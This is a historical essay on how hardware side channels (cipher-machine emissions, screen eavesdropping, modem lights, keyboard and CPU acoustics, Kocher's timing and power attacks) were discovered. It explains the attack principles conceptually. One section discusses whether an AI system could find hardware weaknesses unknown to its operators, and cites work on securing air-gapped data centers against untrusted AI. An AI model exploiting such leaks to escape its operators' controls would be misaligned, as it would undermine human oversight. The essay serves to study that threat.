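# Are hardware side channels found mostly by search, insight, or luck?

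## What hardware leaks are, and how to tell search, insight and luck apart

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about the data it handles. When a computer checks a password, the time it takes, the current it draws, the weak radio waves it gives off and any hum it makes can all vary with the password. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists execution time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as typical sources, and cryptographic keys as a common target. In his textbook chapter *Side Channels* (2020), the security engineer Ross Anderson gives the everyday example of pizza deliveries to the Pentagon, which go up before a military operation and so can reveal it to outsiders without anyone sending a message or breaking in.

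In a covert channel, a sender deliberately uses a similar effect to pass data to a receiver it isn't allowed to communicate with. Two pupils in an exam have a covert channel if they have agreed that one cough means "B". Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues point out in *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (2016) that a side channel can also be used as a covert channel, because one program can influence it deliberately to signal to another program that watches it.

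A fault attack makes hardware compute or store something wrongly, whereas a side-channel attack only involves observing it. Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip causes bit errors in nearby rows, is therefore a fault attack, but writers usually discuss it together with side channels. Anderson does so, and Spreitzer and colleagues divide side-channel attacks into passive ones and active ones, which include interference. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack* entry, written with spacecraft in mind, also groups timing and power leaks with deliberate voltage glitches. This grouping is partly justified, because the same researchers tend to work on both and because Rowhammer errors can reveal the contents of neighbouring memory.

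Some of these weaknesses existed in ordinary equipment for decades before anyone reported them. How people found them, whether by systematic search, reasoning or accident, is evidence about how many others remain and what kind of effort would find them.

### The hardware behind the leaks

Main memory is slow compared with the processor. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that a value can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from memory. Designers therefore place caches, which are small, fast stores, between the processor and memory. A modern Intel processor typically has three levels of cache. When a program requests data, the processor checks the nearest level first. If a copy is there, the data comes back quickly. If not, the request goes to the next level and finally to memory, and the cache keeps a copy in case the program needs the data again soon.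 The contents of a cache therefore depend on what data programs have recently used. Programs often share a cache, so a program that times its own requests can sometimes learn what another has been doing.

Caches and the circuits for speculative execution are part of a processor's microarchitecture, its internal design, which makers mostly leave undocumented and programs can detect only through timing. In speculative execution, a processor runs instructions ahead of time on a guess. If a program's next step depends on a value still on its way from memory, the processor predicts the outcome, saves a checkpoint and continues along the predicted path, so that a correct prediction lets it do useful work while it would otherwise be idle. If the prediction is wrong, the processor returns to the checkpoint and discards the results, which restores the program's own values but not the cache. Data that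 the discarded instructions fetched stays in the cache and affects later timings. Transient-execution attacks, such as Spectre and Meltdown, recover data from traces of this sort.

DRAM, the standard type of main memory, has a different weakness. It holds each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors sit in rows of around 8,000 bits. To read one bit, the chip has to activate the whole row. The charge also leaks away, so the memory must refresh every row, restoring its charge, many times a second. As manufacturers shrink the cells, neighbouring cells interfere with one another more. Mutlu and Kim (2019), in *RowHammer*, explain that activating one row enough times between two refreshes can flip bits in the rows beside it. Refreshing more often gives the disturbance less time to build up. *RowHammer and Beyond* (2019) recommends this as the most likely immediate protection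 for chips already in use, though it uses more energy and slows the memory.

Radio leakage doesn't require such an intricate design. A changing current produces a changing electromagnetic field, and digital circuits work by switching currents on and off. *TEMPEST*, a formerly secret NSA history, describes the emissions of switches and relays as "like tiny radio broadcasts" that can carry half a mile or more through the air, and further along power lines or water pipes. The current also depends on the data. In some chips, according to Anderson, each bit that changes on the internal data lines alters the current by several hundred microamps for a fraction of a microsecond. Distance is the main protection. *Electronic Protection*, an undated text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the usual rule that signal intensity falls with the square of the distance.

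### Search, insight and luck

What was the finder doing when the effect first appeared? The three words are labels for three answers.

In a search, the finder tries many candidates, such as chips, programs or settings, against a fixed test. The test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a result counts as a find. The purest form of search is fuzzing, automated testing with very many generated inputs. A search can find only what its oracle recognizes. Chipmakers, for example, had tools for verifying their designs before manufacture, but Anderson notes that these tools checked whether the logic gave the right answer, not how long it took. More runs of the same tools would not have exposed a timing leak.

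Insight means that the finder inferred the effect before observing it. In 1997 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir argued that anyone able to force chosen bits of a chip's memory to zero could work out a secret key stored there. No one had yet carried out this attack, but optical probing of chips later turned out to be a suitable tool for it.

A discovery is luck if the finder came across the effect while doing something else. Calling it luck doesn't belittle the finder, since many people notice an odd signal and don't investigate it.

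Most real cases involve all three. A search needs an idea of where to look, and a lucky observer usually has a good instrument running and knows enough to be puzzled by the result. A workable rule is to classify each case by what the finder had in place before seeing the effect. If a test was already set up to catch effects of that sort, it is search, however clever the choice of test. If the finder had predicted the effect, it is insight, even if confirming the prediction took a thousand measurements. Anything else is luck, including when an automated test finds something its designers were not testing for. This matters for automation because an identical test run by a machine would yield nothing unless someone, or something, also investigated the results that made no sense.

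### The four steps of a discovery

A single label for a discovery still leaves out a lot. Noticing the effect, seeing that it matters for security, demonstrating it, and generalising it to other machines are separate steps, and different people may take them years apart and in different ways.

A single discovery can involve both luck and inference, as the story that opens the NSA history of radiation from cipher machines shows. During the Second World War, a researcher at a Bell laboratory was testing a mixer, a device that enciphered teletypewriter messages for the American forces. By luck, or "quite by accident", he noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He then examined the spikes and found that he could read the message from them, which required inferring what the machine was doing. The Army's Signal Corps doubted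 that such small signals could matter in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers recorded signals for about an hour from about 80 feet away from a working cipher centre in New York, and within three or four hours had recovered some 75 percent of the text. This demonstration was deliberate, since the engineers knew which signal they wanted and what it ought to contain.

The discovery was not extended to other machines until the 1950s. After the war the people dispersed, the files disappeared, and the problem was apparently forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951 while experimenting with the same model of mixer. American cryptologists then began to examine every other cipher machine they had, and every one they tested radiated. This was search, since they were checking many machines for the same problem. They also found a fourth way for the signal to escape, through fluctuations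 in the voltage of the power line.

Generalising can yield either a variant or a new kind of leak. A variant is a new instance of a mechanism that someone has already reported as a security problem, while a new kind leaks through a mechanism that nobody has reported as one. A method that finds hundreds of variants may never find a new kind, so a count of flaws is not very informative unless we know which sort they were.

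People can notice an effect long before they see that it matters. In 1972 Anderson was learning to program at a schools' computer centre in Glasgow, where a radio in the machine room gave a loud whistle that varied with the data the computer was processing. Some people used the whistle to track down programming errors, and a schoolmate wrote routines that made the computer play tunes. "It never occurred to us that this could be used for mischief," Anderson writes. Speculative execution has a similar history. Designers knowingly built processors that ran wrong instructions and threw the results away. Kocher and colleagues explain that because the processor restored its earlier state, people generally assumed these errors had no consequences for security. More data would not have helped the Glasgow pupils, who could already hear the whistle and lacked only a reason to think of an eavesdropper.

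### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to a wartime mixer and to a modern processor.

1. What was the aim? Someone testing a cipher machine for faults and someone testing it for leaks may see the same spike on the same screen, but only the second is searching for it.
2. What was the trigger? This is the particular reading, crash, conversation or calculation after which the finder took the effect seriously. A calculation points to insight, and a stray reading to luck.
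3. Was the effect already on record? Engineers may have filed it as a nuisance, or an intelligence agency may have kept it secret. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, acknowledges that people in the memory industry were aware of Rowhammer in 2012, two years before his group published the first detailed study of it. A finder who starts from a known nuisance has less left to notice.
4. How many candidates did the finder try? If every cipher machine radiates, a search of one is enough. If one candidate in a million works, nobody will get far without a cheap automatic test.
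5. Did others find it too? Independent rediscovery, the finding of the same flaw by people who did not know of each other's work, suggests that the necessary ideas and tools were generally available. It counts against a rare accident. After reporting Spectre to the manufacturers, for example, Kocher and colleagues learned that a team at Google had found partly the same thing.

The answers can point to different causes. Engineers may have known about an effect for years as a nuisance before a security researcher notices it by accident, and three other groups may then find it within a year. In such a case, it is better to treat the steps separately than to attribute the whole discovery to one cause.

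### What the record leaves out

Most evidence about how a discovery happened comes from the discoverers' later accounts. Research papers normally present a problem, then a hypothesis, then an experiment, whatever order the work happened in. Memoirs and conference talks may instead overstate the role of accident, because it makes a better story. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly this affects accounts of hardware flaws. Even a candid account can support several readings. In a single page of reminiscence, Mutlu describes his group's "stumbling on" Rowhammer, which suggests luck. He also recalls that the group knew of similar errors in flash memory and wanted to learn how common they were in DRAM, which looks like insight by analogy. And in the summer of 2012 the group "set out" to analyse the problem with test equipment it had already built, which sounds like search. All three can be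 true, but a historian who quoted only one would make the discovery seem to have a single explanation. Dated evidence such as laboratory notes, early drafts and messages to manufacturers therefore deserves more weight than later recollection.

The second bias is that failures are rarely published. Conferences, journalists and bug bounties reward attacks that work. A team that tests ten thousand candidates and finds nothing has little to publish, and so does a researcher whose clever prediction turns out to be wrong. Without those failures, we can't tell how often search and insight succeed. We also can't tell how often an odd reading leads to a discovery, because nobody counts the ones that people ignored.

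A long delay before discovery is also weak evidence that a flaw was hard to find. In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018), the security writer Bruce Schneier was surprised that the discovery took so long, though not that designers had been building insecure processors for 20 years. In his view, the designers lacked the expertise to find such flaws, and the people who had it were busy with ordinary software. Anderson adds that nearly everyone assumed verified hardware did what its manual said, so looking seemed pointless. After 2018, by his account, "hundreds of bright research students" took up the subject and reports multiplied, though the flaws had not become easier to find. Judging difficulty requires knowing how many capable people were looking, and for most of the period before 2018 there appear to have been very few.

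### Why the answer matters for AI

This history matters particularly to people concerned about the risks of advanced AI. In an online discussion, one participant asked how hard it would have been for an AI system to find Rowhammer, Spectre or Meltdown if nobody had yet discovered them, and how useful they would have been to it. If finding them would have been fairly easy, an AI system running on today's hardware might find weaknesses that its operators do not know about, and defences that rely on the hardware behaving as documented would be weaker than they seem. A related worry is how to verify international agreements on the use of AI chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines whether an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from all outside networks, could be made secure enough to help enforce such agreements.

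The proposal drew conflicting replies. One respondent said that finding these flaws takes reasoning from first principles, and that nobody is likely to stumble on them by collecting a lot of data from a processor and looking for patterns. Another, who admitted to a naive view, expected the work to be moderately easy to automate. In this view, a model given detailed specifications of existing hardware and its known bugs, perhaps with artificial weak systems to practise on, should learn to find harder bugs.

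These replies are partly claims about history. If the first is right, the major new kinds of leak should have been found by people who predicted something before they measured it, and large automated searches should have produced mainly variants. The second fits better with a record in which most leaks were found by applying a good test to enough candidates. It also faces a practical obstacle, because outsiders usually lack detailed specifications of a processor's microarchitecture. Neither reply leaves much room for luck. An accident like the one at Bell needs a machine, an instrument and somebody nearby who is free to wonder about a spike, and an AI system that works only from documents has none of these.

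Another participant pointed out that the experiment is hard to run directly, because the training data of a model trained on much of the internet already describes Rowhammer and Spectre. Asking the model to discover them would test its memory. One suggestion was to use a model whose training data ends before the discovery, but Rowhammer became public in 2014 and Spectre in January 2018, before language models were capable enough for the test to mean much. Less famous flaws might work instead, though the training data may describe those too. Giving a model a one-paragraph description and having it write the attack wouldn't settle the question either, because that leaves out the discovery, which is the part in dispute.

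## The case for luck: electromagnetic, acoustic and optical leakage

The core of the case for luck is that anyone with a radio receiver, a microphone or a clear view of a machine's indicator lights may notice a leak without having any theory about it. If this is right, physical leaks should mostly be found as nuisances or oddities, by people busy with other work. The same leak should also be found more than once, because the equipment keeps leaking even if earlier reports are forgotten.

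The first military case of leakage was discovered by accident. Nineteenth-century telephone engineers already knew about crosstalk, in which a conversation on one line becomes audible on another, and treated it as a fault to fix. In 1914 armies in Flanders laid field telephone lines with a single wire and let the current return through the ground, to halve the weight of the cable. They soon heard other people's messages, including some of the enemy's. According to Anderson's *Side Channels*, by 1915 listening posts with amplifiers could pick up speech from 100 yards and Morse code from 300, and by 1916 commanders had abolished earth-return circuits within 3,000 yards of the front.

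### The Bell spike and its rediscoveries

The best-known accident in the field is a Bell researcher's noticing a spike on a distant oscilloscope, so the quality of the testimony matters. Jeffrey Friedman wrote the NSA history for *Cryptologic Spectrum* in the summer of 1972, as Schneier (2009) recorded in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, almost 30 years after the 1943 date he gave for the spike. He did not name the researcher, and he wrote that Signal Corps officers had allegedly given a sceptical reply. In Anderson's version, Bell discovered plaintext, the readable message, leaking out in the enciphered text. In both versions Bell had already sold the machine to the government. If Bell had been looking for this sort of leak, it would presumably have looked before the sale, so the accident is believable even though the account is second-hand.

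Discovering the leak by accident did not guarantee that it would be fixed. After the demonstration in New York, Bell's engineers took about six months to identify three separate phenomena behind the leak, and they built a modified mixer to suppress it. To contain the signals, they had to enclose the machine almost completely, which trapped heat and made maintenance very hard. The Signal Corps rejected the modified mixer and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each communications centre. Nothing more was done until 1951, when the CIA was, in Friedman's words, "toying with" the same model of mixer and read plain text from about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. His phrase suggests play or general testing, but he says too little about the CIA's aim to be sure.

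Other countries discovered the effect too. Aldrich, a historian of British intelligence, describes Britain's "rediscovery" of Tempest, the cover name for such emissions, in the early 1950s. Cipher machines were leaking their plain text up to 200 yards away, and the government created a new agency solely to secure its communications. A Dutch physics laboratory independently found the same defect in a widely used Siemens teleprinter. The Soviet Union may have known early as well. Friedman pointed out that the 1954 Soviet standards for suppressing radio interference were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters produced much less interference. A government worried only about radio reception would have had no reason to set stricter limits for teletypewriters.

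These rediscoveries support the case for luck because people repeatedly found the leak without the help of earlier work, as we would expect if it was easy to find by accident. But they also weaken the case, because an effect that so many people find by accident is almost certain to be discovered eventually. Luck may have determined which laboratory found it and in what year, but the discovery itself needed little more than cipher machines, oscilloscopes and time.

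The later American finds also look less accidental than the first. The radio leak was found by luck, but it started a search in which the cryptologists checked every machine they had and looked for other kinds of leak. In the first half of the 1950s, as they "turned over the next rock", in Friedman's phrase, they found that cipher machines also leaked through sound. A single sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording, but soundproofing the room made eavesdropping easier because it reduced the echoes. Ordinary microphones, probably planted to pick up conversation, could record the machines well enough to exploit. Security staff had found such microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

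### Peter Wright and two embassies

British intelligence used both kinds of leak against foreign embassies in London. Most of what the public knows about this goes back to Peter Wright. He became the first principal scientific officer of MI5, the domestic security service, in 1954 and published his memoir *Spycatcher* in 1987.

In the first operation, during the Suez crisis of 1956, MI5 got into the Egyptian embassy and altered a telephone so that it could hear a clerk entering the day's settings on a Hagelin cipher machine. The sound revealed the secret key. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, lists the operation, code-named ENGULF, as one set up to discover the machine's settings from recorded sound. The operation was therefore deliberate, with its aim fixed in advance, and the engineers tried only one target. It is harder to say whether Wright's group came up with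 the idea of using sound on its own or heard about it from the Americans, who had found the acoustic leak shortly before.

The second case, in 1960, is closer to an accident. Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community, and the prime minister ordered surveillance of the French embassy to learn the French position. MI5's scientists noticed that the embassy's enciphered traffic carried a faint second signal, which turned out to be the plain text, and they built equipment to recover it. From then until 1963, MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could read messages to and from the embassy. The scientists had not predicted this leak, but their experience would have prepared them to investigate a faint extra signal. Britain had known about Tempest for most of a decade, and in 1958 MI5 had located Soviet agents' radio receivers by their stray emissions.

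There is reason for some caution about the details of Wright's account. *HASP*, a historian's long essay on his evidence about Soviet wireless traffic, calls his testimony "dubious", though that concerns a different episode. The physics doesn't depend on his word, since the Americans had already documented it. His word matters more for who noticed what, and in what order, and that is how we tell luck from search.

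### Van Eck and the travel agency

Hardly any of this was public in 1985. Two RAND Corporation reports, from 1967 and 1970, had briefly mentioned that computer data might leak, and then the subject moved into classified standards. Civilian experts believed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could reconstruct data from stray emissions. Wim van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* showed that an ordinary television receiver was enough.

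Van Eck's account leaves little doubt that he set out to investigate eavesdropping on computer screens. He worked on electromagnetic compatibility, the study of how devices interfere with one another, at the research laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company, the PTT. He began the project in January 1983 and wrote that defence specialists had known of the problem for over 20 years. In tests, a normal television showed a clear copy of the screen from about 50 metres away, or about 10 metres if the display had a metal case. He estimated that a better aerial and other improvements would extend the range to about a kilometre for plastic cases. In February 1985 he and his colleagues repeated the demonstration in London with the BBC, using a van with a ten-metre mast.

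So van Eck made his discovery by deliberately testing a known principle, but other people had already come across the effect by accident. The PTT's radio control service had received several complaints from television viewers whose sets were showing information from a nearby travel agency. The viewers were intercepting the agency's data without realising it, and thought the reception was bad. Van Eck mentions the complaints as proof that the danger was real, not as the reason for his project. They may still have played some part, since he worked for the PTT.

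He also found that none of the displays he measured exceeded the proposed limits for radio interference. Engineers had by then spent decades measuring the emissions of electronic equipment. This was in effect a very large search, but it used the wrong test. They tested how strong an emission was, but a signal too weak to disturb the neighbours' reception can still carry a readable page, so more of these tests would have passed more equipment without exposing the leak.

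After van Eck, others deliberately tried variants of his attack on other equipment. Researchers tried fax machines, shielded cables and computer networks, and Hans-Georg Wolf recovered card and PIN data from a cash machine eight metres away. In 2006 a Dutch group opposed to electronic voting showed that the machine used for 90 percent of the country's ballots was open to eavesdropping from several tens of metres. The tools also became easier to get. Markus Kuhn explains in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that eavesdropping on modern high-resolution screens requires wideband digital signal processing, but that falling hardware prices have put it within reach of people who are not well-funded spies.

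### The lights on the front of a modem

Joe Loughry's discovery is the best example of luck since the war. In 1994 he was a graduate student at Seattle University, working very late and waiting for a long file transfer to finish. He found himself gazing at his modem's indicators and "started to wonder if there was anything there", he told a Reuters reporter in CRN's *Corporate Spies Can Exploit Computer Lights, Monitor Glow*. The indicators were light-emitting diodes, which respond within tens of billionths of a second, far too quickly for the eye to follow. Many manufacturers had connected them more or less directly to the data line, so the flicker was a copy of the data.

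Loughry and Umphress (2002), in *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations*, followed up the idle thought with a survey. They examined 164 indicators on 39 devices and sorted them by what the light revealed: only the device's state, its level of activity, or the data itself. Fourteen devices (36 percent) revealed the data, which the pair could still read from at least 20 metres away. Nearly all the modems leaked data, as did the serial-port lights of two Cisco routers, but none of the local network cards or disk drives did. The maker of one fax modem appears to have lengthened each flash to make it easier to see, not for security, but this also blurred the data and made the modem safe.

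The survey counts as a search because it applied a fixed test to a fair number of candidates, but its success rate was so high that the size of the search hardly mattered. Somebody who picked one modem at random would probably have found the leak. One result came from a manual instead of a measurement. The manual was for a device that banks used to encrypt their data links, and its circuit diagram showed the indicator lights on the unencrypted side, where they would flash the plain text.

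This case is hard to classify by what the finder had in place before seeing the effect. Loughry had no test running and was not working on security that night, but he hadn't measured anything strange either. He saw what every modem owner saw and became suspicious, which took a little insight. A deliberate survey followed this accidental start.

It is also unclear whether anyone already knew of the risk. Loughry and his co-author searched the literature thoroughly and found no direct mention of it. They did find a novel in which a character uses keyboard lights to send Morse code, a covert channel, and some redacted passages in partly declassified documents that hinted at more. They sent their work to the NSA late in 2000. Loughry recalled that the agency replied about a year later with "thank you very much", which doesn't show whether it already knew.

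Kuhn was working on light at the same time as Loughry and Umphress, who learned of his study, *Optical Time-Domain Eavesdropping Risks of CRT Displays*, during peer review. It showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct readable text from the glow of a cathode-ray screen, even after the light had bounced off a wall. Kuhn had already worked with Anderson on radio emissions from screens, so light was a natural next thing for him to try, and his discovery can be explained without an accident.

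### Keyboards and whining computers

Two sound leaks became public in 2004, with quite different beginnings.

In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations*, Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal hypothesised that the clicks of different keys may differ slightly even though they sound alike to a person. They tested this by training a neural network, a program that learns to classify from examples, on recorded clicks. It identified the right key out of 30 for 79 percent of test clicks, and the right key was among its top three guesses for 88 percent. It could also tell two keys apart from 15 metres away, across a noisy office, with no loss of accuracy. On other keyboards of the same model it did much worse, with the right key among its first four guesses only about half the time.

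The two IBM researchers then investigated by elimination why the keys sounded different. Removing neighbouring keys made no difference, so the surroundings weren't the cause. When they swapped the K and L keys, the network classified each as the other, so the sound depended on the key's position rather than the key itself. They suspected that the plate under the keys acts like a drum, which sounds different depending on where one strikes it. Asonov gave much the same explanation at a conference that May. Computer Weekly's *'Whispering keyboards' could be next attack trend* put the cost of the equipment at about $200.

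Asonov and Agrawal plainly planned their experiment, but they do not explain what made them think of trying a keyboard. Earlier researchers had shown that the noise of matrix printers carries information about the printed text, and others had suggested listening to keys over the telephone. The idea might have come from the printer work, a noisy colleague, or nothing in particular. American analysts had already recorded keyboards and other machinery in secret in the 1950s, so Asonov and Agrawal were, without knowing it, the second group to take the subject seriously.

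The second leak is a noise that many people have heard. Computers whine because some electronic components vibrate slightly when the current through them changes. In *Acoustic cryptanalysis*, a short presentation with a web page, Shamir and Tromer (2004) reported that on every computer they tested, the sound varied with what the processor was doing. In about half the cases, a person could hear the difference unaided. Different keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, produced different sounds. To rule out that the microphone was picking up radio waves, they covered it with a folded handkerchief, which muffles sound but lets radio waves through. They also chilled a group of components near the processor with freezing spray, and the sound changed, which pointed to those components as the source.

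Accounts of what prompted the research are brief. The web page thanks another cryptographer, Pankaj Rohatgi, "for inspiring this research". Much later, Tromer told his university, Boston University, that "this observation evolved into papers" on stealing secrets from the high-pitched noises of electronics (*The Information Security Detective*). An observation sounds more like luck than prediction, but the thanks to Rohatgi suggest an exchange between specialists. Both could be right, so the case is best left as unclear.

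Luck may explain how somebody first heard the whine, but the work that followed was certainly planned. In 2004 the two could hear that keys differed but did not know how to extract a key's individual digits, because the sound changes at most thousands of times a second while the processor works through billions of steps. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) solved that problem in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*. According to their abstract, quoted by Schneier (2013) in *Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, the attack recovered complete 4,096-bit keys from several models of laptop within an hour, using either a mobile phone beside the machine or a better microphone four metres away. Genkin and colleagues also found a related leak in the electrical potential of the computer's case, which an attacker could measure by touching the case with a bare hand.

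### Chips that broadcast and microphones that hear light

Two later discoveries involve parts of a device affecting one another in unintended ways. In 2018 Giovanni Camurati and colleagues at the French research institute EURECOM described Screaming Channels, a leak in chips that carry a processor and a radio transmitter side by side. Electrical noise from the processor gets into the transmitter, which amplifies it and sends it out with the ordinary signal. The team recovered an encryption key from a Bluetooth chip 10 metres away, in a room shielded from radio echoes. By then, researchers had been reading keys from the power use of chips for two decades, and from their faint emissions at close range. Chip designers also knew that a processor's noise could interfere with a nearby radio. A specialist could therefore have predicted the leak, but an experimenter tuned to the radio's frequency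 could equally have found it by accident, and we can't tell from the result alone which happened.

Light Commands (2019) sends a signal into a device instead of reading one that leaks out, so it is closer to a fault attack than to a side channel. A laser pulse can make a microphone register a click. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues varied a laser's brightness to make voice assistants accept commands that nobody had spoken, at distances of up to 110 metres. Anderson notes that the light can come through a window.

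In February of the same year, Loughry (2019), in *Oops! Had the silly thing in reverse*, had reported that an attacker might be able to send information into a computer through its front-panel lights, whose output he had studied earlier. He wrote that the unintended sensitivity of electronics to light was already well known, and gave an example from 1952. His move from studying light coming out to studying light going in is a clear case of insight by reversal. This background makes it plausible that the microphone was tested deliberately, but doesn't prove it.

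| Case | Already on record? | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| Bell's mixer, 1943 | Only as crosstalk on telephone lines | Accidental |
| The same mixer at the CIA, 1951 | Yes, but forgotten | Probably accidental |
| Egyptian embassy, 1956 | Yes, in secret | Deliberate |
| French embassy, 1960 | Yes, in secret | Accidental, by trained observers |
| Computer screens, 1985 | Yes, mostly in secret | Deliberate |
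| Indicator lights, 2002 | No direct mention in print | Accidental start, deliberate survey |
| Keyboard clicks, 2004 | Yes, for printers | Deliberate; source of the idea unrecorded |
| Computer whine, 2004 | Yes, for cipher machines | Unclear |
| RSA keys from sound, 2013 | Yes, since 2004 | Deliberate |
| Screaming Channels, 2018 | Its ingredients were | Unclear |
| Light Commands, 2019 | Light sensitivity in general was | Unclear |

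### An accident needs someone who understands it

Of the eleven cases, four began more or less by accident, four were deliberate, and three are unclear, so a simple count does not favor luck. The sample is also skewed, because it consists of famous cases, and a good story about an accidental discovery helps make a case famous.

The more serious objection to the luck view is that accidental encounters were far more common than discoveries, which suggests that discoveries were limited by a lack of understanding. The Dutch viewers saw a travel agency's data on their televisions and complained about the reception. The pupils in Glasgow used their computer's radio noise to play tunes. Anybody who owned a modem in the 1980s had watched its lights flicker, and many people have sat next to a whining laptop. None of these encounters led to a discovery until somebody knew that a varying signal might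 carry information.

The same accidents probably would not have revealed these leaks to people without the finders' technical background. The Bell researcher connected a spike on a screen with the stepping of a cipher machine and went on to read the message. Wright's scientists had already worked with stray emissions. Loughry, a computer science student, and his supervisor had the skills to build a detector and compare the light with the original data.

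Defenders of luck can fairly reply that understanding was not so scarce either. The Bell engineers who designed the mixer knew exactly how it worked, and they still sold it as secure. Emission security had been a profession for decades when Loughry looked at his modem. Governments had spent billions on shielded equipment, secret standards and test laboratories, but published work dealt overwhelmingly with radio waves. Thousands of people were qualified to ask whether an indicator light leaked data, but as Umphress put it, "no one ever stopped to think about it". On this view, experts can recognise a leak when they meet one, but it is an accident which leak they meet and when.

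Luck holds up best as an explanation for the first leak found in each family. In the recorded accounts, someone noticed the radio leak from cipher machines while doing something else, and the same is true of the data in indicator lights. The embassy operations and the work on cash machines and the voting machine came after people knew what to look for. Sound is the exception among the older leaks, since the Americans found it while searching for other ways their machines might leak information.

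The case for luck is weaker on timing. Kuhn came to optical leakage through the study of radio emissions and published in the same year as Loughry and Umphress, so optical eavesdropping would have become a public subject in 2002 even if Loughry's file transfer had finished early. The leak from indicator lights might have been found a little later, but probably not much later, once Kuhn had shown that light from a screen carries readable text. The accident made a bigger difference in the 1940s. Nobody at Bell or in the Signal Corps seems to have been looking for such a leak, and once the people who knew about it had gone home after the war, nobody on the American side seems to have found it again until 1951.

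## The case for insight: timing attacks and power analysis

Few people may see why a whistling radio or a television showing a travel agency's data matters, but both are much easier to notice than the leaks that made side channels a busy academic subject in the 1990s. Programmers had long known that some calculations take longer than others, and engineers knew that a chip's current rises and falls as it works. Paul Kocher, then in his early twenties, worked out that these variations could reveal an entire secret key. A single measurement rarely reveals the key, so an attacker usually has to guess a small part of it, calculate how the measurements should vary if the guess is right, and compare that prediction with the actual measurements. On this view, the data had been available for decades, but people needed a theory to use it.

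### Guessing a code one digit at a time

A hypothetical lock with a four-digit code shows why a small leak can be so damaging. The lock compares each guess with the correct code from left to right, one digit per second, and rejects the guess at the first wrong digit. The rejection comes after one second if the first digit is wrong, and after two if the first is right but the second is wrong. Somebody with a stopwatch can try the ten possible first digits, keep the one that takes longer, and move on to the second.

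Without the stopwatch, a thief may need to try all 10,000 combinations (10 × 10 × 10 × 10) of a four-digit code. With it, the thief needs at most 40 guesses, ten for each digit. An eight-digit code would take up to 100 million guesses without the stopwatch and at most 80 with it. Making the code longer hardly helps, because each new digit adds ten guesses instead of multiplying the total by ten. The remedy is to compare all the digits before answering, so that every refusal takes equally long.

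The same trick works with electric current instead of time. *Side Channels* shows measurements that Markus Kuhn and Sergei Skorobogatov made on the chip inside a car immobiliser. They tried all 256 possible values for the first byte of its password, and the current looked different for the correct one.

### How Kocher came to timing attacks

Kocher studied biology at Stanford and planned to become a vet. He had learned to program as a boy on computers that his father, a physics professor, brought home with almost no software. As a student he spent two summers at RSA Data Security, where his work included making encryption software run faster. He also tested perhaps 30 to 50 copy-protection schemes for Microsoft from his dorm room, and thinks he broke every one.

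Kocher described what happened next in *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher* (Yost, 2023), recorded for the Charles Babbage Institute. He had been reading papers on how to break ciphers by finding tiny statistical biases in their output, which took far more data and computing power than he had in his bedroom. He knew from writing fast code that multiplications took varying amounts of time on some processors, and that caches also affected the time. He saw that timing would give him much stronger correlations, so dozens, hundreds or thousands of operations might be enough where the published attacks needed billions or trillions. He had learned the mathematics in a single undergraduate statistics class. "I don't remember exactly how I connected the dots," he said, adding that in hindsight it seemed fairly obvious.

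RSA and several related systems use the secret key as an exponent. Simple software for them processes the key one binary digit at a time and does an extra multiplication for each 1. The total time therefore roughly indicates how many 1s the key contains, which is of little use to an attacker. In his 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher acknowledged that people already knew timing could leak data, but wrote that intuition might suggest it would leak only a little information of this kind.

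He noticed that the multiplications also take different amounts of time, depending on the numbers involved, and that an eavesdropper often knows the message that went in. The eavesdropper can guess one digit of the key, work out which messages should take longer if the guess is right, and check whether they do. Only a correct guess accounts for any of the variation in the measured times. As with the lock, the attacker settles one digit before starting on the next, so the total work is the sum of the work for each digit.

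Kocher also predicted how well his timing attack would work before he tested it. For 250 timing measurements, his formula gave an 84 percent chance that the right guess would fit better than a wrong one. The right guess fit better in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5 percent. This is among the clearest cases of inference in the field, although we can't tell from the paper how much trial and error came before the formula.

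The responses to Kocher's first public message, *Announce* (1995), suggest that the idea was not easy even for capable readers. He posted the message to the online discussion group sci.crypt on 11 December 1995, with a link to a draft. Hal Finney thought that software could defeat the attack by always doing the extra multiplication and discarding the result when it wasn't needed. Kocher had warned in the draft that this would not work. Finney soon saw that it fails because the choice between keeping and discarding the result changes the numbers in every later step, and so changes how long those steps take.

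Other readers doubted that the attack could work across a network, where delays vary by far more than the few millionths of a second that matter. Vernon Schryver, who had worked on synchronising computer clocks, thought bribery or violence would be cheaper. Kocher answered that an attacker could average out the delays by taking more measurements, and that an attack ought to be possible over the internet between well-connected sites. Anderson reports that David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a private key from a remote server in 2003 by timing about a million decryptions. Kocher had correctly reasoned that this was possible, despite the doubts of people with long practical experience of networks.

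### From timing to power

Kocher's work on power began while clients were paying him to evaluate products, including smartcards, the plastic cards with a built-in chip that banks were beginning to adopt. He had no equipment for taking chips apart, and he wanted attacks that would work on more than one product. Cipher designers usually assumed that a chip revealed nothing except its output. To Kocher, who knew some electronics, this assumption "felt wrong". He bought the cheapest oscilloscope at Fry's, an electronics shop. Its screen was so dim that he could read it only in the dark, but it showed both the timing variations he already knew how to exploit and information in the card's power consumption.

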